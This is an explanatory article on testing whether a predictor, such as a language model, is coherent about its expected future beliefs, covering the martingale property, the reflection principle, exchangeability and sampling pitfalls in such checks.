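# Estimating a predictor's expected future credence by sampling evidence from its own predictions

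## What should a predictor expect to believe after seeing more evidence?

A credence is the probability that a predictor gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The predictor may be a person, a weather service or a language model, which is a program trained to predict how a text continues. Credences change as evidence comes in, and nobody can know beforehand in which direction, but probability theory requires the average change a predictor expects to be zero. Suppose a predictor gives a claim a credence of 0.30 today and knows that a test result will arrive tomorrow. The credence it expects to hold tomorrow, averaged over the possible results, must also be 0.30, even if no possible result would leave the credence at 0.30.

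One can check a trained model for this property by having it generate possible evidence. The tester records the model's answer after each piece and compares the average of those answers with the model's initial answer.

Conditioning is the standard rule for changing a credence. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the conditional probability P(H given E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), which is the share of E's probability that falls on cases where H is also true. A predictor that learns E and nothing more conditions on E by taking its old P(H given E) as its new credence in H. The old credence in H is the prior, and the new one is the posterior.

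The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a predictor assigns to what it might observe next, given what it has seen so far. A language model computes this distribution explicitly, assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text in its context (its input). Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which might report that a test came back positive.

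### The proof, and a test with two results

For the proof, suppose the next observation will be exactly one of the outcomes E1, E2, ..., En.

1. P(H) = P(H and E1) + … + P(H and En), because the outcomes never overlap and one of them must occur.
2. P(H and Ei) = P(H given Ei) × P(Ei) for each outcome, by the definition of conditional probability.
3. Hence P(H) = P(H given E1) × P(E1) + … + P(H given En) × P(En).

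The right-hand side of line 3 is the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the evidence that would produce it. The left-hand side is the prior.

Suppose a predictor assigns probability 0.30 to H, the claim that a patient has a certain infection. A test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The probability of a positive result is then 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. Cases where H is true contribute 0.24 of that, so a positive result raises the credence to 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632. A negative result has probability 0.62, with 0.06 from cases where H is true, so it lowers the credence to 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.097.

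| Result | Probability of the result | Credence in H afterwards | Change from 0.30 | Probability × credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.38 | 0.632 | +0.332 | 0.24 |
| Negative | 0.62 | 0.097 | −0.203 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.30 |

A positive result more than doubles the predictor's credence and a negative one cuts it to about a third, but the probability-weighted average of the two posteriors exactly equals its starting credence. The upward move is larger (0.332 versus 0.203) but less probable (0.38 versus 0.62), and multiplying each move by its probability gives the same amount, about 0.126.

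The weights in this average are the predictor's own probabilities for each test result. Suppose the test actually comes out positive 60 percent of the time. Over many such patients, the predictor's credence after the test will then average about 0.42, which is higher than its credence before the test. The predictor was wrong about how often the test comes out positive, but it has not broken the rule, because its probabilities are still consistent with each other.

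### What the proof assumes

All the probabilities have to come from one joint distribution, a single assignment of probabilities to every combination of H and the evidence. Suppose a predictor has the right posteriors, 0.632 and 0.097, but gives the positive result a probability of 0.50 when asked about the test separately. Its average posterior is now 0.364. No single number looks absurd, but the numbers don't all come from the same distribution.

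The predictor also has to update by conditioning. A predictor that updates correctly on a positive result but stays at 0.30 after a negative one has an average posterior of 0.38 × 0.632 + 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.426, so it can expect, before any test, to become more confident of H.

Lastly, the outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Suppose the laboratory loses a fifth of the samples for which H is true and none of the others. An average over positive and negative results alone comes to 0.255, which is below the prior because it leaves out the lost samples, and a loss would have made H certain. This mistake is easy to make with free text, because nobody can list everything a news report might contain.

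### Three names for one idea

Probabilists call this the martingale property. In a fair game, a gambler's expected fortune after the next bet equals the present fortune, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Paul Lévy brought the concept into probability theory in 1934, and Jean Ville named it in 1939. For credences, the property means that at every step, the expected next credence, given everything known so far, equals the current one. Suppose the patient above tests positive and takes a second, independent test of the same kind. The credence goes from 0.632 to 0.873 if the second test is positive and to 0.30 if it is negative. The predictor should now give a second positive a probability of 0.579, so the expected credence is 0.579 × 0.873 + 0.421 × 0.30 ≈ 0.632.

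Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the same equation "conservation of expected evidence" and proves it in much the same three lines in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His opening case is the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, in which the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned accused witches. The courts treated an imprisoned woman's fear as proof of her guilt, and did the same with a lack of fear. A judge who reasons this way has two possible posteriors, both above the prior, so no weighted average of them can equal the prior. Yudkowsky also points out that confident predictors can gain little credence from seeing the result they expect and must lose a lot if it fails to appear. For example, suppose a predictor has a credence of 0.95 and thinks a certain result is 90 percent likely. If seeing the result would raise the credence to 0.98, not seeing it must lower the credence to 0.68.

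Philosophers call this the reflection principle. In Bas van Fraassen's 1984 version, a person's credence in H, given that she will later have credence q in H, must be q. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. The averaged version follows from van Fraassen's. By line 3 of the proof, the present credence in H is the sum, over all values q, of the probability that the later credence will be q times the credence in H given that it will be q. Reflection sets that conditional credence to q, so the sum is the expected value of the later credence.

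Sources differ on who first stated the principle, and the answer also depends on which version is meant. Maher (1992) credits van Fraassen's identity to Michael Goldstein's 1983 work as well. Fuchs and Schack (2011), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, credit Goldstein and Glenn Shafer with the averaged version and treat it as a consequence of van Fraassen's version. Spohn (2023) points to his own 1978 work as well as to Goldstein.

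### Why reflection is more than the theorem

The three-line proof concerns one set of probabilities at one moment. The predictor already has P(H given E) before any evidence arrives, and the equation would hold even if the predictor never learned anything again. Reflection concerns an opinion that a person will actually hold later, and the proof does not show that this opinion will match today's conditional probability.

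Fuchs and Schack give an example in which someone's new credence differs from the one he would get by conditioning. A physicist measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as a zero or a one. About half are zeros, and if he conditions on the data, he will bet on the next digit at close to even odds. Then he notices that his string is identical to the first 4,000 binary digits of π. He now wants to bet, at a probability of 0.99, that the next digit will also match π. Conditioning wouldn't give him this credence because his original distribution gave no special weight to π. The theorem still holds for that distribution, but it doesn't describe what he now believes, and Fuchs and Schack argue that he has done nothing incoherent.

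Van Fraassen defends reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to a person when she makes them but together are sure to lose her money. Fuchs and Schack give the general construction, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 percent chance that her credence in H tomorrow will be 0.3, but her current credence in H, conditional on that happening, is 0.5.

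- Today she pays $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, with a refund if tomorrow's credence turns out not to be 0.3.
- Today she also pays $0.04 for a side bet that returns $0.10 if tomorrow's credence is 0.3.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is indeed 0.3, she sells a $1 ticket on H for $0.30.

She can work out today that she will lose money whatever her future credence is. If it is 0.3, she loses $0.20 on the tickets and gains $0.06 on the side bet, a net loss of $0.14. If it is anything else, she gets her refund and loses the $0.04.

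Briggs thinks that such a loss may show only self-doubt, not incoherence. The principle also has justified exceptions, such as for a person who expects to be drunk when she forms the later opinion. Briggs proves a qualified version, which follows from the probability axioms for a person who is certain that she will condition on her evidence and that the evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that her possible evidence forms a complete set of mutually exclusive propositions, that she knows her own credences, and that she has no doubt that conditioning is the right rule. *Van Fraassen's reflection principle* (Pruss 2015) uses a looser condition, that she is certain she will remain rational. Under that condition, her present credence should equal the expected value of her credence at any future time.

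*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) probably gives the most useful formulation for testing a model. It applies to a set of present credences paired with an updating rule, which need not be conditioning. Each present credence must equal the average of the credences the rule would produce, weighted by the present probabilities of the evidence. The argument is based on accuracy rather than bets, with the premise that a credence is irrational if some other number is closer to every credence one might come to hold.

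A language model's present credences are its answers in the present context, and its updating rule is whatever the network computes when the context also includes the evidence. The network's arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the new answer will equal the old P(H given E), so we have to measure whether it does.

### The quantities in the test

A test begins with an evidence channel, meaning a specified source of the next observation and its possible outcomes. The source could be a laboratory result or tomorrow's news report, for example. The table defines the quantities that a tester then collects. Its last column continues the example of the imaginary predictor that ignores negative results, and also assumes that this predictor, when asked, expects its credence to stay the same.

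| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct credence, c | The model's answer about H now, before any added evidence | 0.30 |
| Posterior credence, c(E) | The model's answer about H once E is in its context | 0.632 if positive, 0.30 if negative |
| Sampled expectation, s | The average of c(E) over evidence drawn from the model's own predictive distribution | 0.426 |
| Reported expectation, r | The number the model gives when asked what credence it expects to hold after the evidence arrives | 0.30 |
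| Martingale gap, s − c | How far the average posterior lies from the direct credence | +0.126 |
| Report gap, r − s | How far the reported expectation lies from the sampled one | −0.126 |

The value of s in the example is exact because the tester can sum over both outcomes. With a free-text channel, the tester has to estimate s from samples.

For a coherent predictor that also knows how it will update, c, s and r are equal and both gaps are zero. The direct credence does not depend on the channel, so s must be the same for a blood test, a second opinion and a newspaper story, even if each would move the credence differently. The example also shows why r can't replace s. A model that repeats its direct credence when asked about its future credence will always have r = c, so comparing only those two numbers would not reveal any of the martingale gap.

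A tester does not need to know the correct answer to run the check, so they can compute c and s for a claim about the year 2040 or for an open scientific question. This advantage matters most where people would have to rely on a model's probabilities without being able to verify them, as they would with Scientist AI, a proposed system meant to estimate probabilities and to have no goals of its own.

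## When does averaging over a model's own predictions test anything?

To run the check, a tester compares a model's direct credence with an average over evidence that the model generates. If the tester sets this up carelessly, the two numbers are equal by definition, so every model passes, including an untrained network with random weights.

### An equality that cannot fail

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the model's next-token probabilities:

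P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 given x1) × … × P(xn given all the tokens before it)

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) cites a theorem that a full set of next-step predictions determines exactly one joint distribution over sequences. Any network whose next-token probabilities sum to one therefore defines a single consistent distribution over texts, even if its predictions are bad.

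Let Z1 and Z2 be the first two tokens the model generates, and suppose each can only be 0 or 1. A tester could have the model generate Z1 many times, record the probability it then gives to Z2 = 1, and average the results. With enough samples, the average approaches

P(Z1=1) × P(Z2=1 given Z1=1) + P(Z1=0) × P(Z2=1 given Z1=0).

This sum is the marginal probability of Z2 = 1, the probability that the second token is 1 whatever the first one was. The model only predicts the second token after a particular first one, so it gives no separate marginal probability to compare with the sum. Errors in the average can come only from the testing procedure, such as a small sample or a bug in the tester's code.

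The same is true further along the sequence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have language models answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row. Averaging a model's probabilities for its sixth answer over its own first five answers gives the marginal probabilities for the sixth answer. To learn anything about the model, they have to compare the marginal probabilities at different positions, such as the first answer and the sixth.

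### A two-step example

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- P(Z1=1) = 0.5
- P(Z2=1 given Z1=1) = 0.9
- P(Z2=1 given Z1=0) = 0.5

Multiplying them gives the probability of each pair.

| Z1 | Z2 | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average prediction for Z2 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Adding up the two rows of the table where Z2 = 1 also gives 0.70, as the chain rule requires. But the model gave Z1 = 1 a probability of only 0.5.

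Whether this difference is a fault depends on what the digits mean. If Z1 records whether it rains on Monday and Z2 whether it rains on Tuesday, a predictor can reasonably consider rain more likely on Tuesday.

Now suppose the digits record whether patients in a drug trial recovered, and the patients are listed in arbitrary order. The model gives the next patient a 50 percent chance of recovery. After generating an outcome for that patient, it gives the following patient a 70 percent chance on average. The model has received no new evidence, because the generated outcome came from its own predictions. Here c is 0.50, s is 0.70 and the martingale gap is +0.20. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call such shifts "introspective hallucinations".

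### When order carries no information

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the observations never changes their joint probability. The model in the example doesn't meet this condition because it gives "1 then 0" a probability of 0.05 and "0 then 1" a probability of 0.25.

For Fortini and Petrone, exchangeability expresses what a predictor knows and need not describe the physical process. Someone who draws balls from an urn of unknown composition may judge that the order of the colors is uninformative, in which case her probabilities should be exchangeable. Falck and colleagues give the example of a company halfway through a 100-patient trial of a headache drug that uses a language model to fill in the 50 missing outcomes. Because the trial is designed so that the order of the patients has no bearing on the outcomes, the company's forecast shouldn't depend on whether the model generates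 patient 51 or patient 100 first.

*Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2004) introduced a weaker condition. A sequence is conditionally identically distributed, or c.i.d., if at every point all future observations have the same distribution given the observations so far. In a c.i.d. forecast for the trial, patients 51, 52 and 100 all have the same chance of recovery before patient 51's result arrives. That result may change the chance for the remaining patients, but it must change it equally for all of them.

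To see how these conditions relate to the martingale property, take any history h of n observations.

1. If the sequence is exchangeable, we can swap observations n+1 and n+2 without changing any probabilities. Hence P(Z(n+2)=1 given h) = P(Z(n+1)=1 given h).
2. By the chain rule, P(Z(n+2)=1 given h) is the average of P(Z(n+2)=1 given h and Z(n+1)) over values of Z(n+1) generated from h.
3. Hence the average prediction after one more observation equals the present prediction, P(Z(n+1)=1 given h).

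Line 3 is the martingale property, which every exchangeable sequence has. Line 1 is the c.i.d. condition for the next two observations. Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, note that comparing these two observations is enough to establish the full condition, if the comparison covers every possible history. Line 2 is true of every model, so line 1 holds exactly when line 3 does, and the c.i.d. condition is equivalent to the martingale property.

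### Passing the check without being exchangeable

A c.i.d. sequence need not be exchangeable. Berti and colleagues show this with a modified urn, and a small version is easy to check by hand. The urn starts with one white and one red ball. Someone draws a ball and puts it back with one more of its color, draws again and puts that ball back with two more of its color, then draws a third time.

If the first ball is white, the chance of white on the second draw is 2/3. The chance of white on the third draw, averaged over the second, is 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 2/5, which is also 2/3. If the first ball is red, both chances are 1/3. Before any draw, the chance of white is 1/2 on each of the three draws. The martingale property holds throughout.

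But order matters in this urn. If she draws white and then red, two of the five balls are white, so the chance of white on the third draw is 0.4. If she draws red and then white, the chance is 0.6. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) explains that in an exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, the prediction can depend only on how many observations there have been and how many were ones.

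The urn lacks stationarity, the property that shifting a block of observations along the sequence leaves its joint probability unchanged. The first and second balls are both white with probability 0.333, but the second and third are both white with probability 0.367. Berti and colleagues cite Kallenberg's result that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is both stationary and c.i.d.

A language model could resemble this urn by giving too much weight to the latest items in its prompt. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* that transformers, the networks behind current language models, process each token together with its position. Reordering examples can therefore change the next-token probabilities even when the order is irrelevant. A martingale check might miss this, so a tester who cares about order should also shuffle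 the data and see whether the predictions change.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti links exchangeability to Bayesian inference. If a predictor's probabilities for an endless sequence are exchangeable, the predictor behaves as if each observation were an independent draw from a fixed but unknown distribution, and as if it had a prior over the possible distributions and updated it by conditioning. A model that fails the martingale check on exchangeable data can't be doing this, so Falck and colleagues use the check to test whether models learn from examples in their prompts in a Bayesian way.

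Passing is weaker evidence than failing. The urn passes even though it isn't exchangeable. A predictor that gives every observation a probability of 0.5 also passes, and its predictions are exchangeable, but it never learns. The martingale property does have a long-run guarantee, however. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, cite a theorem that in any c.i.d. sequence, the predictions and the observed frequencies eventually settle on the same values.

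### The same question before and after evidence

Most claims of interest are not the next item in a list. Suppose a tester wants a model's credence that a patient has an infection, before and after a laboratory result. The tester needs two prompts:

- the patient's history, then the question
- the patient's history, then the result, then the question

The direct credence c is the probability of "yes" at the end of the first prompt, and c(E) is the probability of "yes" at the end of the second. The tester generates results from the model, inserts the question after each one, and averages the values of c(E) to get s.

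By the chain rule, s is the marginal probability of "yes" in a text that contains the history, some result and the question, whereas c is the probability of "yes" in a text that contains the history and the question but no result. Neither text is a continuation of the other, so the chain rule doesn't relate the two answers. A model could have c = 0.30 and s = 0.90 and still have a consistent distribution over texts. The two numbers are inconsistent only if we interpret both as credences in the same claim about the patient.

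The check is informative here because the tester measured c separately, so s can differ from it. If the tester instead compared s with how often the model writes "yes" after generating a result and then receiving the question, the two numbers would be the same quantity, and the check would test nothing.

Ordinary training doesn't force c and s to agree. It rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next in each training text, and no part of it compares the answers to two different prompts. Even if a model predicted text perfectly, c and s could differ. Doctors order tests mainly for patients they suspect are ill, so texts that mention a test may describe sicker patients than texts that don't. Such a model could therefore become more confident of an infection merely because the prompt included a test result, whether positive or negative.

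Developers could train models directly for agreement. The Scientist AI proposal includes a training objective that penalizes inconsistent probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests models that have had no such training.

### Three things to average over

A tester can average over further data of the same kind, over a described future observation, or over an unobserved state of the world. The equation has the same form in all three cases, but each case tests a different ability.

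| Average over | Example | What should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Further data of the same kind | More patients from the same trial | The prediction for the next item, before and after the model generates other items |
| A described future observation | Tomorrow's laboratory result | The answer about a claim now, and the average answer once a result is in the prompt |
| An unobserved state of the world | Whether a news source is careful | The direct answer, and the average of the answers that assume each state |

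When the sampled evidence is further data of the same kind, the sampling and the predictions all occur in one growing text, and the tester never has to ask the model for a credence. The check shows whether the model's predictions drift as its own output is added to the text. Kim and colleagues' procedure, which uses repeated answers to one question, is another example.

Drift is a fault only if the model has reason to treat all the items alike, so the prompt should make clear that their order is arbitrary. The model must also be unable to distinguish the real data from the data it generated. Chat interfaces label the user's text and the model's text differently, so for GPT-4, Falck and colleagues requested one item at a time and pasted each one into the user's part of the prompt.

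When the evidence is a described future observation, the check doesn't require exchangeability, because a laboratory result, for example, is a different kind of thing from the infection it tests for. The check uses three sets of answers from the model: its direct credence, its predictions about the evidence, and its credences after each piece of evidence. If s differs from c, these cannot all come from one joint distribution, but the tester can't tell from the gap alone which of them is wrong. This version comes closest to the question of what a model should expect to believe later, because the tester measures how the model actually responds when shown the evidence.

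When the average is over an unobserved state, the model receives no new evidence. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a 0.7 probability that the source is careful. It gives the source's latest claim a 0.8 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The average is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If the model answers 0.60 when asked about the claim directly, its answer depends on whether the tester splits the question into parts. Potash runs this version of the test, asking for each probability in a separate prompt.

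Supposing something is different from learning it. When a tester asks a model to suppose that a source is careful, the model answers with a conditional credence it holds now. This version therefore tests whether the model's present judgments are consistent with each other, not how the model updates, so a model could pass with suppositions and fail with evidence. For example, the imaginary predictor that stays at 0.30 after reading that the infection test was negative might still answer 0.632 when the tester says "suppose the test is positive" and 0.097 for "suppose the test is negative". Those answers average to its direct credence, as they should, but its sampled expectation is still 0.426.

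## How is the expected future credence estimated by sampling?

Suppose a city has closed a bridge for repairs. A tester wants to estimate a model's expected future credence that the bridge will reopen on time, where "future" means after the model sees the next inspection report. The tester can do this in eight steps, without waiting for the report.

1. Fix the claim H and the criteria that will settle it. "The bridge will reopen soon" is too vague, because the model could interpret "soon" differently before and after the evidence. "The city will announce by 30 June 2027 that the bridge is open to cars" leaves less room for that.
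2. Fix the evidence channel and the horizon, which is the date by which the evidence will arrive. Here the channel is the engineers' report due on 1 March 2027. If the engineers might miss that date, "no report" has to be a possible outcome.
3. Give the model the background and the question, and record its direct credence c.
4. Give the model the background in a new context and have it write the report, E. The prompt should not mention c, and it should not ask for a "typical" report, because the model would then write too few unusual ones.
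5. Put the background, E and the question, worded exactly as in step 3, into another fresh context.
6. Read the posterior credence c(E) by the same method as c.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times and average the values of c(E) to get the sampled expectation s.
8. Subtract c from s to get the martingale gap.

In pseudocode, with N samples:

```
c = credence
total = 0
repeat N times:
    E = sample      # unaltered probabilities
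    total = total + credence
s = total / N
gap = s - c
```

Falck and colleagues generated 200 continuations for each setting of their number experiments and 80 for their natural-language experiment. The number needed for a test depends on how much c(E) varies from sample to sample.

To look several observations ahead, the tester adds each sampled observation to the context before drawing the next, and asks the question only after the last one. *Position* (2025) describes this form of the check for prior-fitted networks, which developers train to approximate Bayesian prediction. In the paper's first exploration, the networks' predictions narrowed slightly over the first few steps and then stabilized. The initial narrowing violates the martingale property.

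### The same check in statistical software

Statisticians used this kind of check on their programs long before anyone applied it to language models. A posterior rarely has a usable formula, so programs approximate it, and a coding error can produce wrong answers that look reasonable. Geweke's *Getting it right* (2004) compares two ways of jointly simulating data and parameters, the unknown quantities behind the data. The first draws parameters from the prior and then data from those parameters. The second alternates between the program under test, which draws parameters given the data, and a simulator that draws new data given the parameters. If the program is correct, both methods sample the same joint distribution, so their averages should agree. Geweke used the comparison to find and correct errors in two published articles.

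*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same identity as the language-model test. If someone repeatedly draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it and computes the posterior, the posteriors must average to the prior. The paper also explains that one simulation is not enough, because a correct program will sometimes produce a posterior far from the parameter value that generated the data, and a faulty program with very wide posteriors may include that value by luck. Similarly, a single c(E) of 0.70 is no evidence against a model whose c is 0.30.

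Their own method, simulation-based calibration, uses ranks. For each simulated data set, the program draws a fixed number of values from its posterior, for example nine, and the tester counts how many are below the parameter value that generated the data. If the program is correct, each count from zero to nine occurs equally often over many data sets. Too many counts near the middle mean that the posteriors are too wide on average, and too many near zero or nine mean that they are too narrow.

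*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rank check and the averaged-posterior check are different tests, although several papers treat them as one. For a given quantity, a wrong posterior can pass either test and fail the other. The language-model procedure above is an averaged-posterior check.

Both tests usually miss a program that ignores the data and returns the prior every time. Modrák and colleagues fix this in the rank check by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters, such as the probability of the data given the parameters. In their simulation of a program that ignored its data, ranking these quantities revealed the fault after a handful of simulated data sets.

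A tester can apply the same idea to a language model if the channel has only a few outcomes. In the infection test from earlier, a predictor that stays at 0.30 whatever the result has a gap of zero. But if it also assigns a positive result a probability of 80 percent for infected patients and 38 percent overall, its credence after a positive result should be 0.632. Comparing the credences for each outcome reveals this error, while the average does not. The comparison would also reveal a predictor that overreacts, moving to 0.70 after a positive result and 0.055 after a negative one. The average would miss this too, because those credences still average to 0.30.

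Software testers normally have a prior they can sample directly and a separate simulator for the data. With a language model, a single network supplies c, the evidence and c(E). *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) probably describes the closest statistical method. It takes the posterior that a program has computed from real data, simulates further data from it, and has the same program compute a new posterior from both data sets together. The method starts from real data because the older check averages over everything the prior allows, so opposite biases in two regions can cancel, and a serious fault in a small region can disappear in the average. The language-model test has the same focus because it starts from a particular background.

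Säilynoja and colleagues think biased inference is very unlikely to stay consistent as more data comes in. This is less reassuring about a language model, because its credences can stay consistent simply by not changing in response to new evidence.

A failed check also doesn't show where the fault is. Princeton LIPS's *Testing MCMC code, part 2*, a blog post about Geweke's test, calls this the test's major drawback and recommends testing every component separately first. For a language model, that means confirming that the code extracts the right number from each answer and that the model's probabilities for H and not-H sum to one.

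### Why the sampler must use unaltered probabilities

The average must weight each outcome by the model's own probability for it. Software that runs language models often changes those probabilities to make the text more predictable or more varied. One common setting, temperature T, raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Another, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest.

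Suppose the inspection report has two possible outcomes. The engineers find new cracks with probability 0.9, and the model's credence that the bridge will reopen on time is then 0.25. They find none with probability 0.1, and the credence rises to 0.75. The true average is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30.

| Sampler | Probability of cracks | Probability of no cracks | Average credence |
|---|---|---|---|
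| Unaltered | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.256 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.375 |

A coherent model with c = 0.30 would therefore seem to have a gap of −0.05 under top-p and about −0.04 at temperature 0.5. Taking more samples wouldn't help, since the estimate would converge to the wrong value. The sign of the error depends on the evidence. If the rare outcome were evidence against the claim, top-p and low temperatures would push s up.

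A tester who knows how the sampler changed the probabilities can correct for the change by weighting the samples. Each sample's weight is the model's original probability for that text divided by the probability with which the sampler produced it. At temperature 0.5, a report of cracks gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.988 = 0.911, and a report of no cracks gets 0.1 / 0.0122 = 8.2. The weighted average returns to 0.30. For longer texts, the software alters each token's distribution separately, so the tester has to multiply the altered probabilities of all the tokens to get the denominator.

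Reweighting can fail because a lower temperature makes unlikely outcomes easier to miss. At temperature 0.5, a run of 100 samples has a 29 percent chance of containing no crack-free report, whereas unaltered sampling would almost never miss it. Reweighting also can't undo top-p, because there are no samples of the discarded outcome to reweight. Sampling at temperature 1 with truncation switched off is simplest, but testers can't always do this. Potash notes that most reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't let the user control temperature.

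Discarding samples afterwards can cause the same problem. Falck and colleagues removed continuations with unusual averages to keep a few derailed generations from dominating their statistics. In the bridge example, a similar filter could remove the crack-free reports, which belong in the average. Rejecting unreadable texts is safe only if they are equally common under every outcome, so it helps to report how many the filter removed.

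### Listing the outcomes instead

If the channel has only a few possible outcomes, the tester can skip sampling, ask for c(E) after each outcome, and average the answers, weighted by the model's probabilities for the outcomes. This average has no sampling error from the choice of evidence, and including a rare outcome takes no more work than including a common one.

Potash does this with unobserved states, such as whether a news source is careful, instead of future evidence. A question with K possible states takes 1 + 2K calls, one for the direct answer and two for each state, so a question with two states takes five.

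If the outcomes are short fixed phrases and the developer exposes token probabilities, the tester can read the weights directly, and the sum is the exact value that sampling would approach. Otherwise the tester has to ask the model for a probability for each outcome. These probabilities may not sum to one, although this was a minor problem for Potash. Rescaling them lowered each model's mean discrepancy by at most about a quarter.

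A model's stated probabilities can also differ from the frequencies in its generated text. Suppose its stated probability of a positive infection test is 0.38, but 60 percent of its sampled results are positive. If its credence in infection is 0.632 after a positive result and 0.097 after a negative one, its expected future credence is 0.30 by listing and 0.42 by sampling. Both calculations are correct, but listing tests whether the model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, while sampling tests whether its credences are consistent with the text it generates. The expectation s is defined by sampling, so a tester who lists outcomes with stated weights instead should say so.

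When the evidence is free text, there are usually too many possible reports to list. The tester could sort them into a few categories, but would then be testing a coarser channel. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in its design for Scientist AI. An Explainer component proposes statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor evaluates how probable they are. The system can answer directly or by averaging over a small set of these statements. Because the Explainer is separate from the Predictor, how often it proposes a statement may not match the probability the Predictor gives that statement. An average that ignored this difference would have the same bias as one from an altered sampler.

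### Choices that change the result

A tester must first choose how to read a credence, either by comparing the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" or by asking the model to print a number. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats these as two separate measurements. In one of his examples, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that adds no information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The phrases mean the same thing and their total is still 0.60, so a tester who tracked only one of them would wrongly conclude that the model's credence had changed. In Dixon's experiments with two models, probabilities derived from wording outperformed printed numbers. He obtained them by calibrating the raw phrase probabilities against known cases, because a phrase's raw probability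 is not a credence in the state the phrase describes.

A distorted reading can create a gap where the underlying credences have none. For example, the coherent infection predictor has credences of 0.30 before the test and 0.632 or 0.097 after it. If its printed answers exaggerate these credences by squaring the odds, it prints 0.155 before the test, 0.746 after a positive result and 0.011 after a negative one. The expected printed posterior is 0.29, so the gap is +0.14. Using the same method to read c and c(E) is necessary but doesn't prevent this.

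Next, the tester decides how to present the evidence. Potash introduces each added fact with "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following", which discourages the model from doubting it. The tester can instead insert the report as if it had arrived, which is closer to what will happen in March and better for testing how a model updates. But a model may treat a report dated five months ahead as fiction, so the prompt should also say that the date has passed.

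The evidence can be the full record or a summary. For a single sample, even a coherent model will usually give different credences after a ten-page inspection report and after "the engineers found new cracks", because the summary leaves things out. The average credences should still agree if the tester summarizes every sampled report by a fixed rule and gives the model that rule, because the summaries are then another evidence channel. If s then differs between the two formats, the model is mishandling at least one of them. If the model doesn't have the rule, the test is flawed. For instance, if the summarizer mentions only bad news, a summary with no bad news is strong evidence, but the model lacks the information to treat it that way.

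Learning E is also different from learning that someone reported E. In Scientist AI's training data, Bengio and colleagues write most ordinary text as "someone claimed x" and reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proven results. A tester who confuses the two can create a large gap. Suppose a clerk reports every positive infection test correctly but also reports half of the negative ones as positive. A reported positive is then weaker evidence of infection than a positive test.

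- The clerk will report a positive with probability 0.38 + 0.31 = 0.69.
- A coherent predictor that knows about the clerk goes to 0.391 after a reported positive and 0.097 after a reported negative, for an average of 0.30.
- If the tester samples the clerk's reports but pastes them in as established results, the same predictor goes to 0.632 or 0.097, for an average of 0.466.

The tester would record a gap of +0.17 for a predictor that made no mistake. Generated news stories carry the same risk, because a model may write a story to which it would not assign full credence. The prompt in step 5 should therefore name the source from which the model sampled in step 4.

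Finally, the model may reason in writing before it answers. Its credence c then depends on the reasoning it generates, so the tester should average c over several runs. Token probabilities also become harder to interpret, because the next token may mostly repeat a conclusion the written reasoning has already reached. The model may also use its reasoning to calculate c by averaging over possible results, in which case the test partly compares two versions of the same calculation. Potash found no evidence that longer reasoning about a question made answers more or less coherent. The tester should use the same reasoning setting in steps 3 and 6.

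### Controls

Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answer, so the tester should also insert a neutral passage that has the same length and format as the evidence but no bearing on H. For the bridge, this could be an inspection report on an unrelated building in another city. Suppose c is 0.30, the credence after the neutral passage is 0.36, and s is 0.42. Half of the gap between c and s then appears without any relevant evidence, so that half need not come from how the model weighs evidence about bridges. The model is still inconsistent, since an irrelevant report shouldn't change its credence. Neutral text can be hard to find. For example, "The report is not ready yet" suggests that the repairs are late.

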